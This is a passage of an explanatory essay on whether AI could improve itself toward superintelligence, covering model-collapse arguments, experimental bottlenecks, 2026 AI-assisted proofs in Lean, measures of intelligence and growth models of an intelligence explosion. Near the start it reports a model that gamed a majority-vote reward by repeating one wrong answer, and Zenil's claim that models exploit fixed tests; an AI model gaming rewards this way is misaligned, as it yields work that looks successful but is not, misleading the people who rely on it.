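Results are less encouraging when models rely only on their own judgments. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2026 finding that self-training reliably improves a model but levels off clearly below training with correct outside labels. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which a model treated the majority vote among its own answers as correct. Its performance improved at first and then suddenly collapsed, because the model had learned to get rewards without solving the problems. A model can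 do this, for example, by giving the same wrong answer every time, since that answer always wins the vote.

### Zenil's proof

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil argues that this kind of failure is inevitable. He assumes that each new model trains on a mixture of data, with a share α fresh from the real world and the rest produced by the previous model. If α stays constant and the model can fit any mixture perfectly, its error is multiplied by 1 − α in every round. With 10% fresh data, less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds.

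Real training is imperfect, so suppose each round also knocks the model's average output off course by a random amount with variance s². Without fresh data, these errors accumulate like the steps of a drunken walk, and after n rounds the total variance is ns². With a constant share of fresh data, it settles at

s² / (α(2 − α)),

which is about 5s² for a share of 10% and 50s² for a share of 1%. So even a little contact with reality keeps the drift finite. Zenil's central assumption is that a self-improving AI would have to become autonomous, so α would fall toward zero and the drift would no longer have a limit.

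But a machine with its own instruments could keep α high without help from people. Zenil's result is closer to the claim that a machine cut off from the outside world can't keep learning about it.

The proof also assumes that the successor learns to match all of the old model's output. Reinforcement learning with a checker doesn't do this, and Zenil says his results don't cover systems like AlphaZero. But he says that no perfect checker exists for language in general or for the physical world, and that in those areas a learned judge would degrade and the model would learn to exploit any fixed test.

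He states this last part without proving it. An imperfect judge can lead to collapse, as majority voting did, but it doesn't have to. In the example with the 40% model, the judge missed a third of the mistakes, yet the model improved to 67% and stayed there. Developers can also give a learned judge new human ratings, so it needn't train only on the model's output. Zenil contrasts a language model, which predicts what a script will print, with a system that runs the script. Many language models now run code as they work, so the contrast is now weaker. In the revised version of the paper, Zenil and colleagues accept running code as an outside check.

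Even a perfect checker doesn't solve one of the problems in the proof, which is that the model's attempts become less varied. In a simple example, the quality of a model's attempts at a task follows a bell curve. Each round, a checker keeps the better half, and the next model is a new bell curve fitted to that half. The average rises by 0.8 standard deviations in the first round, but the spread falls to 60% of what it was, so the next gain is only 0.48, then 0.29. The total gain never exceeds about 2 of the original standard deviations, however many attempts the model makes.

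This is a crude model, but it may help explain why Yue and colleagues found that training raised scores on a single try but reduced the number of problems solved within 256 tries. The process needs new variety as well as a reliable check. AlphaGo Zero got some of that variety from an opponent that kept improving and from random noise added to its search. For a language model, new problems and longer exploration could provide it, which is one reason developers want systems that set their own problems.

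### What only experiments can supply

When existing data leave a question open, someone has to run an experiment, and often many. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good light bulb filament, according to Understanding AI. The essay argues that people who expect a singularity have drawn the wrong lesson from chess, where a program has the complete rules and can calculate ahead. By contrast, a general finds out what the enemy will do when the battle starts, and a company finds out whether people want a product by trying to sell it.

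Better reasoning can reduce the number of trials. If each of Edison's tests had taken a day, trying all 1,600 materials in turn would have taken more than four years. An AI that could rule out 99% of them from known chemistry would have needed 16 days, or a single day with 16 test benches. But directly testing whether a bulb lasts 1,000 hours takes six weeks no matter who runs the test. Engineers can run the bulb at a higher voltage so that it fails sooner, but they first need experiments to learn how voltage affects its lifetime.

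Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* is the essay's main target, answered this objection in an interview with the essay's author. He argued that a less capable designer might settle on a molecule that works only if several measurements are exactly right. A superintelligence could search many more designs for one that would work whatever the measurements turned out to be, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. This is a good reply for problems where such a design exists and known science is enough to identify it. It doesn't help with finding out whether a drug taken for ten years causes cancer, because the unknown fact is what we are trying to learn.

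In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord includes missing data among the things that could end an intelligence explosion early. He points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge. He also notes that existing data, together with whatever an AI could collect during the explosion, contain very little information about many subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words and knowledge that depends on a particular setting. A surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on tissue is probably an example of both. An AI could therefore be extremely intelligent in general but have no way to learn certain skills.

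Ord warns that a lack of data could stop an intelligence explosion far below the limits of intelligence itself. People often assume it would stop only at those limits, and so imagine the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. He adds that even unlimited computing power might not help in subjects where nothing can reliably score the output. The cap wouldn't have to be permanent, since an AI with laboratories and robots could collect the missing data. But it could then learn only as fast as it could run experiments, and some of those take years.

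## Whether AI has produced knowledge that people did not have

Since 2025, AI companies have claimed many discoveries, mostly in mathematics, where research doesn't have to wait for experiments. The significance of each claim depends on whether the result was new, whether anyone independent has checked it, and how much people contributed to it.

Companies have mistaken existing results for new ones before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found solutions that already existed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Finding existing solutions is useful, but it doesn't produce new mathematical knowledge.

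### Better algorithms from a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. People give it a working program and a second program that scores the results. Language models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Most changes make the program worse, but the system discards those that score poorly.

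AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the grid of blocks, and again for each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

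The saving of one multiplication compounds in large matrices, which consist of blocks within blocks. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns has five levels of 4×4 blocks, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, as many multiplications as the old one.

Abraham Waksman had already published a method in 1970 that takes only 46 multiplications. But it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices, so it doesn't work on larger matrices split into blocks. Among methods that do, 48 multiplications was a new record for ordinary and complex numbers. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying out the formulas. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, but they didn't supply the method.

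Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. The improvements were real discoveries, though all were on problems where people already knew how to score an answer.

### Sixty-eight open problems

A proof is harder to score than a program's speed, so most recent claims rely on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

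Companies rarely publish their failures, so their announcements don't show how often AI succeeds. Epoch AI, a research group, tried to measure this in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It asked Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, to choose the unsolved ones he thought most significant and difficult, and he chose 68. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

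OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. The whole Astra run cost about $20,000. Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which don't count toward its score. Over all attempts it solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
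| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 asks about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

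Each of the three extra solutions cost more than $300, so the spending limit on the scored run affected the score. But the successful attempts together cost less than $5,500, and nearly all the remaining money went on failed attempts. Astra made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems and solved none.

This is the clearest evidence that AI has found new mathematics. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, and the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists no tested model with a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026. A separate program checked each proof. People chose the questions and approved the formal statements, but nobody guided the model while it worked. Having to write everything in Lean probably also lowered the scores. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in May 2026, its proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million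 lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the English proof could cite.

By October 29, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems. OpenAI released many of those solutions at once that month, and has disclosed much less about its attempts than Epoch has about its own.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which people had solved only one.

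In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, the company announced a proof that a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, the force f has to satisfy

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu.

Anyone can write down a flow that speeds up to infinity and then use this equation to work out what force f would produce it. Usually f becomes infinite too, which proves nothing, since an infinite force would be expected to produce infinite speed. The hard part is finding a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand.

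About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together as agents, found the proof in roughly 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the AI followed a plan that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing, which was to build blowups from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces could add up to a rough one. The AI overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

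The agents found the missing step, but OpenAI's staff also guided their work. The staff started after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

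The rumor concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used AI to prove blowups in related equations. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the two kept in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, and later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

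The proof is better established than the story of who influenced whom. Anyone can run the Lean check. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay Institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled", though it would take its time over a review. The version with no outside force was still open. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have solved that too, but they did not release a file of numerical data that one key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the claim.

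### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, so it makes little sense to accept or reject the collection as a whole. A manuscript written only in ordinary mathematical prose is an unverified claim until somebody reads it. Epoch lists Bloom's problems as solved. The release also included work on four of the Millennium problems, but not necessarily solutions. Its result on the Hodge conjecture, for instance, covers only one special family of geometric objects.

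Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, accepts that many of the results are correct. But in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he calls the release hostile, because AI can write papers much faster than mathematicians can check and understand them.

OpenAI handled its next big claim differently. On October 26 it announced progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. Its model had proved the first of the problem's two parts, that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says that five outside physicists recruited by OpenAI checked that the formal version matched the real problem. On November 10 they said they were satisfied, but that they did not fully understand the model's 1,147-page written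 proof, which OpenAI had not yet shared with anyone else.

This result also extended a research program that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI did work that people could have done but didn't. Witten guessed that a solution to the second part of the problem, which has no such program to build on, was still far off.

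### The Riemann Hypothesis

The year's largest claim came on November 20, when Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the best simple formula predicts about 130 too many. Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of such errors depends on where the zeta function equals zero, and he hypothesized that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If they do, the error for numbers up to x is at most √x × ln x / (8π) once x passes a few thousand, or about 550 for a million. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found every one on the line, but a single exception further out would make the hypothesis false.

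Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarizes his account of who did what. He began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses calculus in a way that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that step with a series of transformations, and Claude worked out how many the proof needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

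The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, soon checked the proof independently. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 21, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms.

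That is strong evidence, and it doesn't rest only on a company's claim. The Oxford number theorist James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). That listing is not a sign of doubt about the proof, because the prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

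The division of labor between Alpöge and Claude is harder to establish. The main evidence for it comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show which of them had the important idea.

Almost every mathematician already believed the hypothesis and wanted a proof that would explain why it is true. So far they don't have that explanation. Alpöge did not release a written version, because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he said the code was "full of garbage". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that a proof and the understanding of it had become "two quite different things".

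### What the proofs say about independence

Of the four kinds of independence from training data, these cases best support the ability to reach truths that appear nowhere in the data. No text contained Astra's counterexample to problem 1 or a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Both follow from axioms people already had, but so does every theorem that a human has proved.

The evidence that AI can outperform the people whose work it was trained on is strong but narrower. In the scored run, Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 problems, none of which mathematicians had solved. But people had posed all of these problems, and in the most famous cases they had also found the general approach.

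Klainerman thinks this is the important limit, because solving problems is only part of mathematics and the deeper part is inventing concepts. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, in terms of the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his idea transformed algebra while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman asks what score a machine could have followed to get from Newton's physics to Einstein's. By contrast, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions.

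Klainerman is right that correct proofs don't by themselves show an ability to create theories, but proving theorems and creating theories are hard to separate. Galois developed new concepts while answering an existing question about equations. The Riemann proof might contain a new concept or only an enormous amount of bookkeeping, and nobody will know until people have understood it.

None of this shows a model that keeps learning after its training. OpenAI's agents shared ideas by sending messages, and to get better agents partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, the company switched them to a newly trained version of the model. The proofs also provide no evidence about unintended goals.

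A few famous proofs also can't show whether discovery as a whole has sped up, because that takes records over time. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records for cyber security, mathematics and algorithms in METR's *Notes*, a series of informal studies from a group that measures AI abilities. Their study came out before the Navier–Stokes proof and the October release. A later count for mathematics would need careful interpretation, since hundreds of results came out on one day and far more people now use AI on old problems.

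### Why exact checking matters so much

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. In September 2026, as Reuters reported, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen gave a different account in *The New York Times*, saying that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the group had already made at least part of the discovery. The credit due to Claude then depends on what it added, and nobody can settle that by running a proof checker.

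The lack of an exact check matters even more during the search. Suppose a model produces 10,000 attempts to prove a new theorem and only one is right. Lean rejects the other 9,999, leaving the correct proof. Now suppose the model is equally good at finding drugs, so that one in 10,000 candidates works, but the best available test wrongly passes 1% of the failures. About 100 bad candidates get through along with the good one, so a candidate that passes has only about a 1% chance of working.

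A better test would help, but in medicine that usually means a trial with patients. Mathematics needs no new evidence, so mistakes there waste only computing time. Success in mathematics shows how much AI can find under those conditions, but not that it can do the same where someone has to run about a hundred trials to find one drug that works.

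## Whether superhuman intelligence is one measurable thing

It's fairly clear what would confirm Tsimerman's prediction that AI will be superhuman at mathematics. "More intelligent than humans" is much vaguer, because nobody agrees on how to combine mathematics, medicine, negotiation and everything else into one score. Chalmers's argument seems to need such a score. His AI++ is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, which makes sense only if both distances can be measured on the same scale.

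### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing person or organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also thinks much better.

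Thinking faster or running more agents requires no new kind of thought. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's argument that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a human, which would let it do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Even then, it could have only ideas that a competent engineer would eventually have had. Running many agents at once has a similar effect. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours it took to find the Navier–Stokes proof, they put in about 100 years of running time in less than four days.

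Once AGI exists, making it faster or running more copies mostly takes more and better computers, so these two forms are easier to believe in than the third. They are also easier to measure, since anyone can count copies and time them. But adding copies does little to speed up work in which each step depends on the one before, and a faster AGI still has to wait for experiments.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) cites Vinge's point that a dog wouldn't learn chess just by thinking faster. Walsh adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which faster chips may not shorten. Speed doesn't turn one kind of mind into another, but this is less of a problem for AGI, which by definition can already do human intellectual work.

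Quality is harder to define. According to the literature review, Kaj Sotala argued in a reply to Walsh that an AI might surpass people through more powerful mental representations. Numerals are a simple example of how a representation can help. The same person, working at the same speed, would find long division routine with ordinary digits but very hard with Roman numerals.

### A score for any agent

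The best-known attempt at a general measure is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

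Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

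There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter can't weight them all equally. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference.

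The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learning program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher, since it could learn at least a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, admit that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

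Under those weights, if the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to an agent's score. Describing a hospital or a law court would take far more bits, so the abilities people care about most would barely affect the score. The weights also depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. If a different language shortens one environment's description by 20 bits, that environment counts about a million times as much.

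Scores also have a ceiling of 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1. If the best human scored 0.1, nothing could be more than ten times as intelligent. On this measure, an AI "orders of magnitude" above people might be impossible, even if it could do everything that believers in the singularity expect.

### Skill per unit of experience

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, thinks that performance alone doesn't measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from its practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and each play 100 practice rounds of a game that neither they nor their developers have seen before, the one that then plays better is more intelligent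 by this definition.

Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill without giving it intelligence. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or supply enormous amounts of data. Even a lookup table that finds the most similar past situation and copies the response could do well at a video game, given enough examples.

OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, learned from 45,000 years of play, about 40,000 times as much as a person gets from 10,000 hours of practice. Yet within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

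By this definition, an AI could outperform people at every existing job and still be less intelligent than they are. Its lower intelligence would matter in new fields where data are scarce, but wouldn't make its work less useful. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. He also sees no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit, so his definition allows for superhuman intelligence.

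### Many abilities and one ranking

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has only one dimension, and that neither discusses intelligence at length. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this assumption the linear model, which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale.

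A single measure of intelligence works fairly well for people. Those who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, g. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. Good runners also tend to be above average at swimming and sit-ups, so one could calculate a general fitness score, but a high score would not mean that someone could survive on Venus. Human thinking is also specialized. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a program that simply keeps going to the farthest remaining point.

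Machines don't have to follow the human pattern. Mathematicians had failed to solve any of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test, but GPT-6 Astra solved two of them on every attempt and never solved most of the others.

Go shows more clearly that a single scale can fail, even within one board game. KataGo easily beats amateurs, amateurs beat a program that researchers trained to exploit KataGo's weakness, and that program usually beats KataGo. If each player had a single rating, the usual winner could not have the higher rating in all three pairings.

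The strange-intelligence paper concludes from this unevenness that an AI's failure at an apparently obvious task doesn't by itself show that it lacks general intelligence. Nor does a high IQ score show that an AI has broad abilities, because the correlations that make IQ tests informative about people may not hold for machines.

Even without a single scale, "surpasses human intelligence" can have a clear meaning. If a machine outperformed the best people at every intellectual task, it would rank above them however anyone weighted the tasks. That is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. But the weights would matter if the machine were better at most tasks and worse at some, or if someone wanted to know how many times more intelligent it was.

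Chollet made a different objection in a 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he described the brain as only one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. He argued that human intelligence is mostly stored in civilization and that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself.

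He is right that Einstein would have discovered little without other people's mathematics. But an AI learns from civilization's written record, including its mathematics, and can use many of the tools people use. People with similar access to that record also achieve very different things. The objection is stronger against a machine thinking in isolation than against thousands of copies of an AI working inside a large company.

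### Whether AI research is enough

An intelligence explosion could begin with a machine that is very good at AI research, even if it is bad at other things, such as writing poetry. Thorstad notes that Chalmers could replace "intelligence" throughout his argument with another term, such as the capacity to design AI systems. Each machine would then be better than its predecessor at designing machines that design machines.

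Restating the argument in terms of design ability avoids having to measure general intelligence, but it weakens the evidence. Chalmers compared Turing with an average person to show that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the result. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that intelligence brings design ability. The example also doesn't fit the restated argument, because Turing's computers arguably couldn't design anything and the gap between his design ability and an average person's may have been very large.

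Walsh makes a related objection, which he considers one of the strongest. He says that people who argue for a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognizing speech, but this didn't help them improve their learning algorithm. People still had to do that. Yampolskiy (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* that Walsh didn't deny that machines would surpass people. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth would follow.

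Walsh's objection counts against the idea that any intelligent machine will automatically improve itself. It is weaker against a machine that people train specifically to do AI research, because improving learning algorithms would be its task. He also asks why human-level intelligence should be the tipping point. In the restated argument, the tipping point is when AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed it up, which could happen before or after AI matches people at everything else.

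A series of AI systems, each better at designing AI than the last, would eventually produce an extremely good AI designer. This would lead to superhuman ability in chemistry or law only if the systems it designs also became good at those subjects, and some of the necessary data may not exist.

### The same progress on different scales

People who agree on which machine is better can still disagree about how fast machines are improving. Thorstad argues that ability grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly.

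Thorstad also challenges the view that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so on this view computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what "intelligent" means here, and why such an increase would make a system proportionately better at designing AI.

The chess and Go results depend on the Elo rating scale, which is logarithmic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as another has odds of 2 to 1 of winning. A lead of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten. Ignoring draws, a program that keeps improving against a fixed opponent does as follows:

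| Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If a chess program gains 400 rating points every ten years, its rating rises linearly and its odds of winning rise exponentially, but its share of wins barely rises after the first few decades. All three measures are of the same games, and Ord concludes that it's unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential.

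This answers part of Thorstad's argument. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.33. Ten doublings then add 500 points and multiply the odds by about 18. So if ability means the odds of winning, exponential growth in computing power does produce exponential growth in ability.

But ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase in computing power, far more than the 18-fold improvement in the odds. For the odds to keep pace, each doubling would have to add about 120 Elo points. Thorstad's broader claim, that ability grows less than proportionally to computing power, would therefore still be true on both scales. His other examples don't use Elo ratings, so this reply doesn't automatically apply to them.

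Walsh remarked that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures its logarithm. So if a defender of the singularity chooses the scale with the steepest curve, Chalmers's proportionality thesis must also hold on that scale.

Changing the scale can't remove every difference, however. If a quantity grows past every finite level before a fixed date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does, so if there is a mathematical singularity on one, there is also one on the other. Growth can still be faster than exponential on only one of them.

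### When a score goes to infinity

Some measures aren't similar in Ord's sense, because one has a maximum and the other doesn't. His example is a machine's mean time between failures, the average time it runs before making a mistake. If mistakes come at random and at a constant rate, the chance of finishing an eight-hour job without one is:

| Mean time between failures | Chance of a faultless eight-hour job |
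|---|---|
| 8 hours | 36.8% |
| 80 hours | 90.5% |
| 800 hours | 99.0% |
| 8,000 hours | 99.9% |
| Infinite | 100% |

If engineers eliminated every source of error by some date, the left-hand column would go to infinity. The right-hand column would reach 100%, which is impressive but not mysterious. Ord compares this to a mistake physicists once made about black holes. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations, a quantity became infinite at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that this came only from the choice of coordinates. The singularity at the center remained in any coordinates.

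The most widely used measure of general progress in AI has the same property. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks on a computer, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's time horizon. If a system made mistakes at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its time horizon would mean halving that rate. Exponential growth in the time horizon would then mean that the rate of mistakes halves at regular intervals.

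METR's tasks take people up to 16 hours, and METR says it can't use them to estimate longer horizons. But Ord's point would still apply if METR had an endless supply of longer tasks. A system that never failed would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to half. It would be perfectly reliable at the type of professional computer work METR tests, but it might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or be unable to keep learning on the job. Another AI could also be much more capable at the same type of work, solving harder problems with less computing power.

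## When self-improvement would speed up without limit

An intelligence explosion requires feedback, in which each improvement helps bring about the next. A machine that never made mistakes would have an infinite time horizon, but that alone wouldn't be an explosion. Even with feedback, progress can speed up without limit, settle into steady growth or fade away, depending on whether research effort grows faster than improvements get harder to find.

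### Faster computers that design faster computers

The American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out an early model of this in the 1980s, and Toby Ord gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI programs take over all the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the programs run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on:

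2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

When each doubling ends, the time left until year 4 equals the time that doubling took. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within four years, and computer speed passes every finite level before year 4. This is singular growth, meaning growth with a true mathematical singularity.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more careful model that also includes human scientists and money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 for the humans alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and let s be yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

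dc/dt = sx and d(ln x)/dt = kc.

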